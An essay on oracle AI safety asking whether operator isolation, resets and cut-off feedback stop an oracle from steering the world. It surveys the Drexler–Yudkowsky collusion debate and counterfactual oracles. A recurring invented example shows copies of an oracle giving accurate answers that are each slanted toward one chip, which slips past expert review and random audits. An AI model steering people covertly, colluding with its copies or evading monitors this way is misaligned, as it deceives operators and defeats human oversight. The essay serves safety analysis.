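# Whether an oracle AI can steer through operators it cannot observe

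## What an oracle AI is, and what isolating its operators cuts off

An oracle AI is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. A person, called the operator, asks it a question, reads the answer and decides what to do next. AI safety researchers have discussed the design since at least 2005, mainly as a way to use a machine far more capable than any human expert without letting it act on the world directly.

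An oracle AI only answers questions, but it can still influence events because operators act on its answers. A capable oracle could steer, which means choosing answers for their effect on the world and not only for their accuracy or usefulness to the operator. One proposed safeguard is operator isolation, a rule that operators do not see one another's questions or answers. The hope is that an oracle that reaches people only one at a time cannot build a plan that depends on several of them.

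### Why researchers proposed oracles

*Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a mailing-list message titled *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that the main attraction of the idea is that the goal of answering questions seems easier to specify than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would wish it. His example was a system whose goal is to find the most accurate answer it can in five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. Before taking a step, people could ask the system what would happen if they did. They could also seek its advice on how to build more ambitious systems safely.

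A second argument starts from disagreement about values. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build different values into an AI that acts on its own, but could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately. Human values take a great deal of description, so a designer who can leave them out has much less to get right. The argument is persuasive about the size of the task, but requiring accuracy does not settle which answer the operator gets. Most questions worth asking have many accurate answers, which differ in what they put first, what they leave out and which example they use.

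Similar objections are as old as the proposal. Bostrom's message was a reply to Michael Wilson, who had warned on the same list that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan of action lets it reshape reality through them. Twenty years later, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a question-answering system trained to have no goals of its own. They acknowledged that its answers would still affect the world by informing users' decisions.

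*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that an oracle gains from making the world more predictable if its designers score it on how well its predictions come true. This gives it a reason to steer even if it has no grand ambition. For example, a trusted oracle that forecasts a fall in share prices may set off the selling that makes the forecast come true.

### Controls on the answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom gave the fullest early treatment of oracle AI in *Thinking inside the box* (*Minds and Machines*, 2012). They examined the available control methods one by one and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* is a shorter companion paper that covers much of the same ground.

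One control they considered is a limit on the length of answers. At the extreme, the oracle may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which leaves it little room to be persuasive. The main purpose is to slow down social engineering, in which the oracle talks an operator into doing something for it, such as connecting it to the internet. There was some experimental evidence for this risk. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had played a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers who would win $10 if they refused to let it out, and he persuaded them to let it out in three of five attempts.

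Restricted replies still leave some room for a message. One reply chosen from three carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, but twenty such replies allow 3<sup>20</sup> combinations, or about 3.5 billion. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also notes that the more often the oracle answers, the more chances it has to pass on something secret. More detailed answers raise the risk too. An oracle that may state a probability to three significant figures can choose from roughly a thousand replies each time, although its operators may then need fewer follow-up questions.

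Limiting an oracle to short answers also doesn't stop it from steering people through the content of those answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that even a series of "undetermined" answers could push events in one direction. Suppose engineers ask about two lines of research, and the oracle gives clear answers about one but answers "undetermined" to every question about the other. Money and effort will tend to follow the clear answers, without anyone having to decode a hidden message or be won over by a clever speech.

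To guard against secret messages, they suggest having independent experts check the oracle's answers for hidden content. The experts would have much more to find if the oracle were writing in code than if it merely favoured one option in plain sight.

They also consider a reset, which means wiping the oracle's memory after each answer so that every answer comes from a fresh copy. The companion paper places this first among the measures that limit what the oracle knows, ahead of running it inside layers of simulated computers and restricting the information it receives. It claims only that a reset prevents certain long-term plans from forming. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, read the 2012 paper as a warning that isolation guarantees little if the AI is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with those of the people it serves.

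### Twenty operators and one chip

In much of this early work, one oracle faces one gatekeeper. Isolating operators matters when there are many of them. In an invented example, twenty operators sit in separate rooms, and each asks the same oracle one ordinary question. A materials laboratory asks which compounds to test next for carrying heat away from electronics. An insurer wants a way to grade fire risk in data centres, and a standards body wants a draft procedure for measuring how much energy processors use. A university is revising an engineering course, and a bank is deciding whether to lend to a factory. The oracle would like one type of computer chip to become the standard.

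Every answer is accurate and useful, but each slightly favours the same chip. The laboratory receives a sound list of compounds, headed by one that suits the favoured chip. The insurer receives a defensible grading whose temperature bands put that chip in the cheaper class. The draft for the standards body tests energy use with the workload on which the chip does best, chosen from several that would be fair. The course outline takes its worked examples from the same chip.

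An expert reviewing any one of these answers would have no reason to object. Random testing would not help either. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends that testers pick answers at random after the oracle has given them and check them exhaustively. A thousand such checks would give a good estimate of how far to trust the rest, but they test whether answers are correct, and all of these answers are correct.

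Small leans can matter when there are enough of them. If the favoured chip starts with a 20 percent chance of becoming the standard (odds of 1 to 4), and each answer multiplies those odds by 1.05, twenty answers multiply them by 1.05<sup>20</sup>, or about 2.65, which raises the chance to about 40 percent. Real effects would probably not multiply so neatly, since buyers may ignore the insurer, makers of rival chips may fight back, and several of the answers may bear on the same decision. Still, a lean too small for any reader to notice in one answer could help the oracle considerably across twenty.

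### Three separations

People who speak of "isolating" an oracle may have any of three things in mind, and each cuts a different path.

Operator isolation prevents operators from sharing the oracle's answers with each other. The insurer cannot compare its answer with the laboratory's and see that both favour the same chip. Nor can two operators combine pieces of text that mean more together than they do alone. The rule does not restrict the operators' other actions, so the laboratory still publishes its results, the insurer sets its prices, and the standards body issues its test.

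Giving an answer to only one reader can also change its value. In an example from Mattsson and colleagues, two rivals each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if both find it. With no advice, each can expect half the treasure. If an oracle tells only one of them where to look, that player always finds it, has to share it half the time, and so expects three quarters. If the oracle tells both, each expects half again. The answer is the same in both cases, but it helps a player only when the rival doesn't have it. A rule limiting who may see an answer therefore doesn't always weaken the oracle.

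Feedback is information the oracle receives about what operators did with its earlier answers. Removing it cuts a different path, from the world back to the oracle. Without feedback, the oracle never learns whether the laboratory tested the compound at the top of the list, and it cannot adjust later answers if the laboratory did not. Feedback is hard to block completely because questions can contain it. If the standards body mentions that most laboratories have recently switched to a certain compound, the oracle learns how part of its plan is going. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* goes further and argues that a superintelligent oracle could deduce huge amounts from any question, and that the people asking could not know how much they had revealed.

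A reset keeps the oracle from carrying information from one run to the next. The copy that answers the insurer has no record of the laboratory's question or of another copy's answer to it, so it cannot continue an earlier copy's scheme unless it can work out the scheme for itself. A reset does not remove what every copy starts with. If the system prefers one chip before it is asked anything, each fresh copy will prefer that chip too.

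These cuts can be made singly or together, and ordinary chatbots show some of the combinations. Chatbots are not strictly oracles, since many can now also take actions, but they answer a very large number of people who do not normally see one another's conversations. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* puts the weekly users of ChatGPT alone at more than 1 billion. Those users are in something like operator isolation by default, though they are free to compare answers.

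For any one user, the other two separations are often missing. Many chatbots keep memories of past chats and tailor later answers to them, as *Tracking Conversations* (2026) describes, so a user who reports how some advice turned out is giving the chatbot feedback. A "temporary chat" uses no earlier memories and stores no new ones, much like a reset. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLMs as Oracles* that if many people defer to the same few systems on similar personal questions, the companies that run those systems gain outsized influence over people's values and judgments. This can happen without any plan by the AI and without users talking to one another.

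None of the three separations closes the answer channel. With all of them in force, twenty fresh copies still give twenty answers to twenty people, who then act on them. LessWrong points out that an oracle is never causally isolated from the world, because it has at least one channel for questions and one for answers. Some designs restrict the answer channel or change the oracle's incentives for using it. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short fixed list of answers, and a counterfactual oracle earns its reward only when nobody reads its answer. Narrowing the channel makes an oracle less useful. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, mentions a system that would only report whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. People might be able to build it safely, but no one can see how it would help with the larger dangers of AI.

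### What would count as a planned effect

In the example, let p<sub>0</sub> be the chance that the favoured chip becomes the standard when the oracle picks among equally good answers without regard to chips, and let p<sub>1</sub> be the chance when it picks among them to promote that chip. The oracle can steer if p<sub>1</sub> is clearly higher than p<sub>0</sub>. A separation protects against steering to the extent that it lowers p<sub>1</sub> towards p<sub>0</sub>.

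There are two ways for p<sub>1</sub> to rise. Each lean may help a little regardless of what the other answers contain, as in the arithmetic above, in which case the copies have nothing to coordinate. Or the answers may have to fit together. For example, the standards body's test might favour the chip only when manufacturers cool it with one particular compound, and the laboratory's list would have to point to only that compound. The second kind of plan requires more of the oracle, since each copy has to know or guess what the others will answer. A reset hinders this kind of plan but does very little against twenty leans that each work alone.

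Researchers and critics have pointed to three ways separate answers might still combine. The first is reassembly, in which the answers or their effects come together after leaving the operators, as when a chip buyer reads the laboratory's published results, pays the insurer's prices and has to pass the standards body's test. The second is convergence on a focal point, an option that copies unable to communicate might each choose because they expect the others to choose it. The third is hidden encoding, in which an answer contains a message that its reader does not notice but another copy of the oracle, or some other system, can later read.

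## The view that separated oracles cannot keep a joint plan together

If a plan needs several answers to fit together, the copies giving those answers have to cooperate, even if they cannot talk to each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the harm that groups of AI systems could cause, uses the word "collusion" for unwanted cooperation between AI systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that designers can readily prevent collusion, even among oracles far more capable than people.

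### Trust from the arrangement of systems

Drexler wants people to use superhuman oracles to work on AI safety itself. The usual objection is that nobody could trust the answers, and that a second oracle asked to check the first would cover for it. Drexler replies that trust can come from how the systems that produce and check an answer are arranged, even if no single system deserves trust. Several different systems compete to propose answers and several different critics look for faults, so a deceptive answer gets through only if every critic keeps quiet about it.

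Adding critics helps expose a deceptive answer only to the extent that the critics differ. If ten critics each have an 80 percent chance of keeping quiet and decide independently, the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 percent. If the ten are copies that reason identically, they all make the same choice, and the chance stays at 80 percent.

The argument depends on designers being able to control what information reaches each system, in training and in use. Drexler has stressed, in reply to criticism, that it does not depend on the systems having limited intelligence. He argues only that designers can build a group of oracles that will not collude, which leaves open whether any particular group of separate oracles meets the requirements.

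In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler restates the argument and extends it to large projects. Competing AI models propose plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems. Specialised agents then carry out the steps, while separate systems monitor the work and report to people. Drexler dates the idea to around 1990, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it.

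### The conditions that help or disrupt collusion

The 2019 report lists five conditions that make collusion easier and their opposites, which make it harder. Drexler later added a sixth pair, free and limited communication.

| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many |
| Effect of defectors | The scheme works even if some refuse | The scheme fails unless everyone joins |
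| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Communication | Any two actors can exchange information | Information flows through a few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and mostly hidden |
| Knowledge | All the actors know these circumstances, and know that the others know | The actors lack shared knowledge of circumstances that matter to the scheme |

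Adding participants can make a joint plan harder to sustain, because any of them might refuse, make a mistake or expose the scheme. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market where language models, instructed to maximise profit, set prices for competing sellers for up to 1,000 rounds. Two sellers that valued future profits highly kept prices 22 percent above the competitive level. With three such sellers the figure rose to 36 percent, but it was 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five, which never settled on a shared price. An extra participant therefore does not always weaken collusion.

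The number of defectors a scheme can survive can matter more than the number of participants. If twenty actors each have an independent 80 percent chance of joining, the chance that all twenty join is about 1 percent, while the chance that at least twelve join is about 99 percent. Drexler's proposal relies on this difference. A single honest critic is enough to expose a deceptive answer, so the deception would need every critic to join.

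Similar actors tend to want the same things and can predict one another more easily. Actors with opposed objectives may gain by exposing each other. In the pricing experiments, pairing a patient seller with one that cared only about immediate profit cut the price rise from 22 to 10 percent. Pairing a language model with a simpler trial-and-error program left prices only 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level. Pairing two language models that differed only in size still raised prices by 21 percent, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed.

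Communication lets actors agree on a plan, divide the work and change course when something goes wrong. Without it, each has to guess what the others will do. Even indirect signals can help. The sellers in the pricing experiments had no private channel, but they could usually see one another's past prices. When Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's prices from one of two sellers, the price rise fell to 7 percent.

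Repetition matters because it lets actors reward cooperation and punish betrayal. *On heterogeneous objectives* (Christiano, 2015) gives the example of two agents that can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns the thief 1 point. If the other agent stops the theft, the thief loses 2 points and the other agent gains 1. In a single round, each agent does best to stop the other, so neither steals. If they meet every day, each can let the other steal for as long as the favour is returned.

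An agent that breaks this arrangement gets 2 points that day, one for its own theft and one for stopping the other's. After that it gets nothing, because the other agent no longer lets it steal. If each agent values a point tomorrow at a fraction δ of a point today, keeping the arrangement is worth 1 + δ + δ<sup>2</sup> + …, or 1/(1 − δ), which is at least 2 whenever δ is at least one half. For an agent that will never play again, δ is effectively zero, so it stops the other agent's theft. The arrangement also depends on each agent seeing what the other did.

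Shared knowledge matters because an actor willing to join a scheme must also know that the scheme exists and expect the others to take part. Christiano points out that a single round may not stop the cookie thieves if each understands how the other thinks. Each might then work out that the other will cooperate, without exchanging messages.

Drexler's list is plausible, but researchers have measured only parts of it, mostly in markets. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on interactions between AI systems, still wants to fund work toward general results on how the systems' similarity, number and communication affect collusion.

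### Applying the list to twenty operators

In the chip example, the three separations create several of the conditions that disrupt collusion. Together they limit the channels between copies, give each copy only one decision and hide the results of the other copies' decisions. A copy may not know how many operators there are or what they asked.

These protections work only if the separation is real. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had worked out how to communicate. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post about the same incident, distinguishes the wish to collude from the ability, and argues that very simple measures would have stopped those agents despite their strong wish to work together. Operator isolation,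 a reset and a lack of feedback all limit a copy's ability to collude without changing what it wants.

The copies in the example share a training history, an objective and a way of reasoning, so they lack the diversity Drexler relies on. Real systems often lack it too. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, an online discussion of his forecasts, contrasts the many specialised AI services he described with an industry built around a few large models. The running instances of each model are copies of each other.

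Shared aims remove much of the difficulty that Drexler's conditions rely on. Each cookie thief had a reason to stop the other and held back only because of the prospect of future cookies. The copy answering the insurer has no such reason to spoil the laboratory's answer, since both copies have the same goal of making a particular chip win. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* counts unwanted cooperation as collusion even when the systems' interests already agree. It also notes that a common cause can correlate their decisions without explicit communication. Shared training could be that cause for copies of one model.

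This also weakens the protection that comes from using many oracles. Twenty copies that respond in much the same way are closer to one actor than to twenty conspirators who might each back out. Drexler has accepted in discussion that, for some purposes, designers must treat several copies as a single source of information.

The plan also does not need every operator. In the earlier arithmetic, twenty small leans raised the chip's chance of becoming the standard from 20 to about 40 percent. If five answers have no effect, because the operators ignore them or the copies see no safe way to lean, the remaining fifteen multiply the odds by 1.05<sup>15</sup>, or about 2.08, and the chance still rises to about 34 percent. A plan in which every answer had to fit with every other would be much more fragile.

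Drexler did consider oracles that are almost completely isolated. In his worst case, each oracle works out that others like it exist and decides to cooperate with them without observing them. He answers that systems this capable would also work out that different systems exist, including rivals and judges, and would see that deception was risky. That answer depends on someone having built the rivals and judges. In the chip example, a copy that reasoned equally well would infer that there were nineteen copies of itself and no critic. Yudkowsky's objection that very capable systems would find a way to cooperate anyway is therefore harder to dismiss in this example than for the systems Drexler had in mind.

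### What survives when one planner gives every answer

Drexler describes a group of different systems that check one another. Twenty isolated operators, however, may all be dealing with a single planner, and the rule that keeps them apart does not provide a check. The critics he describes also look for deceptive answers, whereas every answer in the chip example is accurate. A critic would have to check which chip each answer favours, and would probably need to see many answers to notice the pattern.

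His point about communication still holds after the change, at least for plans that depend on new information. Suppose the test and the laboratory's list must point to the same cooling compound, as in the plan above, and two hundred compounds would work equally well. The copy drafting the test cannot find out which one the laboratory's copy chose. If both choose at random, they have a one in two hundred chance of matching. Copies of one model may match far more often than that, so experiments on their unprompted choices matter, but they still cannot share a fact that only one of them has learned.

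Plans that depend on events are also harder to carry out. If the standards body's test helps only after the laboratory publishes, a copy that doesn't know the date cannot tell whether to wait. These limits remain even when every copy wants the same outcome, because they come from the copies' lack of information.

Limiting each copy of an oracle to a single decision gives only partial protection against joint plans. Christiano suggests dividing a system's work into small decisions, each made in effect by a separate agent with little power to carry out a complex plan. This appears to rule out schemes that rely on promises or repeated play. But the agents in that proposal care only about their next payoff, and resetting a copy after one answer doesn't limit what it cares about. A copy that wants the chip to become the standard years from now has a reason to use its one answer to that end.

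Model diversity also remains a useful safeguard that designers could add. Suppose they divide the twenty operators among three unrelated models, and only the model answering seven of them favours the chip. Seven slanted answers multiply the odds by 1.05<sup>7</sup>, or about 1.41, which raises the chip's chance from 20 to about 26 percent, compared with 40 percent if one model that favoured the chip answered all twenty. Designers could also use a different model to look for slanted answers.

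Not every difference between the models would help, however. The pricing experiments suggest that swapping in a smaller language model might achieve little. Different goals are not always enough either. Christiano warns against combining several systems that each pursue their own long-term goals, because designers should expect the systems to end up serving some mixture of those goals. That mixture may exclude the operators' aims unless at least one of the systems shares them.

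## The view that capable systems will coordinate anyway

Yudkowsky argues against Drexler that very capable AI systems will cooperate whenever they all gain by it, however people arrange them. He gave his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of grounds for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. He also makes an argument there that bears on oracles, that people cannot judge an answer by reading it because its consequences depend on a world they only partly understand.

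### Cooperation without a meeting

Yudkowsky imagines a world that contains humanity and twenty superintelligences (systems far more capable than any person) with different goals. He expects the twenty to cooperate and leave humanity out. A party to a deal needs some assurance that the others will keep it, and a superintelligence could get that assurance by reasoning about another system's code. People can't reason reliably about such code, so they can't join the deal.

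In one of his examples, a system that secretly wants to make staples designs microscopic machines, and a system that secretly wants to make paperclips checks the design for safety. Without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify the commitment, it approves the design. In a simpler version, the designer hides code in the design that would create a new superintelligence to divide the universe between the two systems. A superhuman checker would recognise this code, which a person would miss.

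In both versions the checker examines the designer or its work, but the copy that answers the insurer in the chip example never sees the laboratory's copy or its list of compounds. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the ideal form of such a deal, in which the systems read one another's code, negotiate terms and adopt a single shared set of goals. Twenty separated copies cannot negotiate, but they have one advantage over the staple maker and the paperclip maker, because each can use itself as a model of the others.

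Yudkowsky also describes a way for systems to cooperate without inspecting their particular partner. Each system considers a range of systems it might be dealing with, estimates how likely they are to cooperate, and cooperates if the estimate is high enough.

Christiano's cookie thieves can show where the threshold comes from. Suppose they meet only once, both try to steal, and each thinks there is a probability q that the other will make the same choice about whether to interfere. An agent that lets the other steal gets 1 point if the other does the same and loses 2 if the other stops it, for an average of 3q − 2. An agent that stops the other gets 2 points if the other lets it steal. If the other stops it too, it gains 1 and loses 2, for a total of −1. Its average is 2 − 3q. Letting the other steal is therefore better when q is above two thirds. Two copies of one model could be that confident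 about each other, though strangers might not be.

The calculation uses an agent's own choice as evidence of what the other agent will choose. Not every theory of rational choice allows this. Christiano suggests in *On heterogeneous objectives* that designers could favour ways of making decisions that are easier to analyse.

*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* gives a fuller account of how systems might cooperate without exchanging anything. It argues that some action is best for any situation and goal, so systems that get better at reasoning should come to reason more alike. Each could then predict the others from its own conclusions. The essay compares them to two suspects who know each other well and have agreed to say they were at a café. If the police ask them separately what they ate, they may give the same answer without having rehearsed it. A third suspect who doesn't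 know the other two will tell a different story, and people would be in that position when dealing with superintelligences.

However, the suspects can match their answers more easily because they know they are both under suspicion, and the police are asking them about the same evening. A copy of the oracle that wanted to match another copy's answer would first have to guess what question the other copy had received.

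### Judging an answer by reading it

Yudkowsky's second argument, which doesn't depend on cooperation, is that a capable AI considers options people would never think of, and that the world is too complicated for people to trace all the effects of its answer. He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know.

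He goes further and argues that people could never fully check an answer powerful enough to remove the danger from AI. He reasons that if they could foresee everything a plan would do, the AI that wrote it would be weaker than they are in that area. His claim seems too strong as a general rule, since a solution can be much easier to check than to find. For example, a computer can verify each step of a mathematical proof that nobody could have discovered. But the insurer's grading of fire risk has no such test, because an expert can confirm that its temperature bands are defensible without knowing how they will affect the market for chips.

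How far the argument applies to an isolated oracle depends on which passage of *AGI Ruin* one uses. In one place Yudkowsky says a powerful enough system could take over through any medium-bandwidth channel of influence, and in another he specifies a two-way channel with humans. An oracle without feedback can send answers out but receives only its operators' questions. Elsewhere he writes that producing outputs for people to look at is probably enough for a system much smarter than they are, especially after training on vast amounts of internet text. On that view, the oracle has already learned how people behave and doesn't need to watch its operators. That is plausible for habits that most people share, but the training text may not reveal what one laboratory will do next month.

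### The exchange with Drexler

Yudkowsky and Drexler argued about this online after Drexler restated his case. Drexler presented his conditions as a counterexample to the claim that superintelligent systems will always collude. One workable arrangement would refute that claim, even if other arrangements fail. He quoted Christiano's 2015 remark that the case for robust collusion rests on many unstated assumptions, and added that seven years later he had still not seen an explicit version of that case.

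Yudkowsky replied that if all twenty superintelligences do better by cooperating, it takes a certain hubris to imagine that people can get them to betray one another. He wrote that they might think of a strategy people had missed, such as conditional cooperation, which he said was hardly mysterious.

Drexler replied that this argument was not relevant to his proposal. He thought that fear of collusion had led people to dismiss promising approaches to safety, and that dismissing them should require something like a theorem.

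Yudkowsky said that people should not expect a formal proof that capable systems would coordinate. He granted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences must include one that would betray the rest, though that might not help people. He thought the harder question was which systems current training methods could produce before a disaster. He could believe that relatively weak systems would fail to cooperate, but he asked what people could do with them that would stop someone else's stronger system from destroying the world six months later.

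Drexler's demand for a theorem is fair when someone claims that collusion is inevitable. It is less useful to a designer who wants to rely on a particular set of separations. The designer needs evidence that those separations work, and the lack of a proof that they must fail is not much evidence.

Drexler answered that weak systems could still excel at limited tasks such as engineering design, strategic planning and mock contests between attackers and defenders. People could use these systems to build strong defences before more dangerous ones appeared.

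Yudkowsky thought it would be safer, though still probably fatal, to build one AI that thinks only about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. AI systems set to spy on each other must think about other minds and about deception. This is a drawback of the AI critics Drexler proposes, since catching a deceptive system requires some of the same skills as conspiring with it. Isolated copies don't have the same need to think about other minds. For example, the copy that answers the insurer can grade fire risk without thinking about any other AI.

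### Whether the systems have goals at all

The disagreement is partly about what a superintelligence is. Drexler objected that the word makes intelligence sound like a kind of mind, when it is a property that many kinds of system can have. His example was the language model, which learns to predict text and can imitate a person who has plans without having plans of its own. Another participant asked how a system like that would detect when to deceive anyone. Without context it cannot distinguish a test from real use, and training tends to remove reasoning that doesn't improve its answers.

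Drexler (2025) returned to the point in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, arguing that evolution favoured animals that preserved themselves, while developers select AI systems for how well they do the tasks people give them. By default, he says, such systems work when asked and pursue nothing in between. He objects that the pessimistic story depends on AI systems being entities with goals, all of them inevitably coordinating, and then rebelling. He accepts that an AI could pick up human ambitions from its training text or acquire goals from how people train and use it, but regards these as risks that designers can address.

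Christiano gives a more technical reason for doubt. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, changes a model in small steps to improve its answers to the questions it has received. In simple mathematical settings, the method guarantees that over many questions the model does nearly as well as any fixed alternative would have done on the same ones. Such training doesn't reward a model for giving a worse answer now in order to influence what people ask later. But real neural networks fall outside those settings, and Christiano allows that training might produce a system that plans on its own and is willing to collude.

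If Drexler and Christiano are right about a particular oracle, it has nothing to coordinate for. The chip example assumes the oracle has a goal, so their argument bears on how likely the example is but doesn't address what an oracle with such a goal could achieve.

Developers may also be unintentionally making AI systems more inclined to cooperate with each other. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* points out that developers now train AI agents to work together on coding projects too large for any one of them. The post predicts that this will teach the agents to put the group first and to coordinate without discussing it. It also argues that developers probably can't limit this teamwork to approved projects.

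In *Help peer*, Goedecke interprets one agent's private reasoning in the OpenAI incident that Wijk and colleagues investigated differently. The agent noted that helping another agent would not benefit its own task, then reasoned that the group might find a way forward that it could also use. Goedecke takes this as a sign that current models do not treat another instance's task as their own. One agent's notes are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that copies of a model share a goal. If each copy wants to do well on its own question, the copies have no joint plan to pursue, and the chip plan requires them all to want the same change in the world.

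### Whether opposed goals would prevent cooperation

A participant in the discussion with Drexler argued that misaligned systems would have more or less random goals, and so no more reason to cooperate with each other than with people. Yudkowsky replied that systems with different goals can still gain from cooperating, unless their goals are direct opposites or something equally unusual.

Another participant, TekhneMakre, defended this point with a game, and Yudkowsky endorsed the reasoning. Suppose people will shut down two AI systems unless the systems cooperate to prevent it. If they cooperate, they survive and toss a coin for control of the universe. Each values its own control at 1 and being shut down at 0. If their goals are exact opposites, each values the other's control at −1, so the coin toss is worth 0 on average and neither has a reason to cooperate. If each instead values the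 other's control at 0, the coin toss is worth one half on average, so both do better by cooperating.

The first participant replied that alliances like this last only until one side can overpower the other, and that a system might just as well ally with people, particularly if it shared some of their aims. Yudkowsky answered proposals of that kind by saying that people don't understand the systems well enough to join such an alliance, and that if they did, they could bargain with a single AI without an elaborate arrangement of several.

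Setting some systems to find fault with others might make their goals opposed enough to prevent coordination. Yudkowsky conceded that exactly opposite goals could give at least one system a reason to betray the other, but said nobody knows how to specify an AI's goals that precisely. Christiano is more hopeful about nearly opposite goals, since they leave the two systems with little to gain from a deal. But he also notes that two systems may be rivals under the rules of a game and still both benefit from changing the rules.

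A contributor to a discussion of the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal for building safe AI from several components, found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed ensembles but sided with Yudkowsky about two-player games with no further constraints. An example of such a game is AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. There, the contributor expected the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems became more capable. Each debater needs to collude with only one other system, and no third system is present to expose them.

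The same contributor preferred to use AI inside procedures that give correct results however clever or devious the AI is. For instance, an AI might suggest where a program should look for a solution while the program does the checking, so a bad suggestion would only waste time. The AI then has little influence to trade with anyone. Most questions in the chip example have no single correct answer that a program could check, so this approach would protect only a few of the twenty operators.

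Opposed goals do not come into the chip example at all, because the copies all want the same chip to win.

### What a copy would have to know

Christiano, much like Yudkowsky, describes a pressure to coordinate: if two parts of a system would both gain from a deal, making it hard for them to bargain only puts a barrier in their way. The systems need to find only one route that the designers failed to block. This is the strongest reason to distrust a list of precautions, but it applies best to barriers that a clever system can get around. A system may find every strategy available given what it knows and still lack the information to carry one out.

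In the plan with the cooling compound, another copy cannot work out a choice that the laboratory's copy made at random, however intelligent it is. If the laboratory's copy followed a fixed procedure, another copy could repeat it and arrive at the same compound, but only if it knew what the laboratory had asked and anything else the laboratory had mentioned that affected the choice.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats failure to coordinate as a danger separate from collusion, and lists unequal access to information among the causes of such failure. People who share a goal often fail to coordinate.

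When the oracle sees neither its operators nor its other answers, Yudkowsky's first argument depends mainly on each system being able to model the others. Copies of one model may understand each other's reasoning almost perfectly. But to carry out a plan whose parts must fit together, they would also need to work out each other's circumstances from their shared training and a single question.

One reply to *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* describes how an AI could be given very little information about its situation. Many software services read a request, return a result and keep no record of either. An AI run this way might check the next five minutes of a hospital patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, assess whether a building is structurally sound. It would have no information about when the request was made, who sent it or whether anyone was watching. Its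 developers might also have shrunk the model to run quickly, leaving it no time to reason about other copies. The commenter does not claim this arrangement is foolproof, and it would work less well for requests that need more context, such as a university asking for help with a whole course.

The OpenAI incident is weak evidence on this premise, because the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied coordinated through a shared message board. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* notes that they often got in each other's way even with the board. One agent asked everyone to wait, then complained that another had overwritten its files.

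A copy needs to know far less when its slanted answer helps without depending on the other copies' answers. To favour the chip, the copy that answers the insurer only has to know that cheaper insurance will encourage people to buy the chip. Yudkowsky's second argument matters more for this kind of plan, because the insurer can read the whole answer, find nothing wrong with it and still help the chip to win.

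## The view that the oracle's motive matters more than the walls

In the chip example, every copy of the oracle has the goal of making the same chip win, and the separations only limit how it can pursue that goal. Stuart Armstrong, who helped write *Thinking inside the box*, later looked for ways to remove an oracle's incentive to steer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes perfect walls around an arbitrarily intelligent oracle whose only goal is to maximize its reward. It also assumes that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would lead people to release it, and that once free it would get the highest possible reward. Such an oracle gives that answer however good the walls are, because doing so maximizes its reward.

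Two proposed designs, the counterfactual oracle and the low-bandwidth oracle, both rely on the favourable assumption that the oracle cares only about the reward its designers set. An oracle that developed a preference for one chip during training would keep that preference under either design.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

If designers switch an oracle off, unrewarded, before anyone sees its answer, it has no reason to manipulate readers, but it also has no reason to get the answer right. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem with an erasure event, a random event that hides the answer from everyone. It happens with some small probability ε, and the oracle can't predict when. If an erasure happens, an automated system waits for the actual outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before people read the answer.

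Suppose the question is how much profit a company will make. Call the profit F and the oracle's forecast o. The reward is

R = I<sub>E</sub> × S(F, o)

where I<sub>E</sub> is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster earns the highest average score by reporting what it really expects. One such rule is S = −(F − o)<sup>2</sup>. If F has mean μ and variance σ<sup>2</sup>, the average score is −σ<sup>2</sup> − (μ − o)<sup>2</sup>. A forecast that nobody reads can't change μ or σ<sup>2</sup>, so the oracle does best by setting o equal to μ, the average profit in a world where nobody sees the forecast. An answer that would talk its reader into something earns nothing extra, because it has no reader on the only occasions that count.

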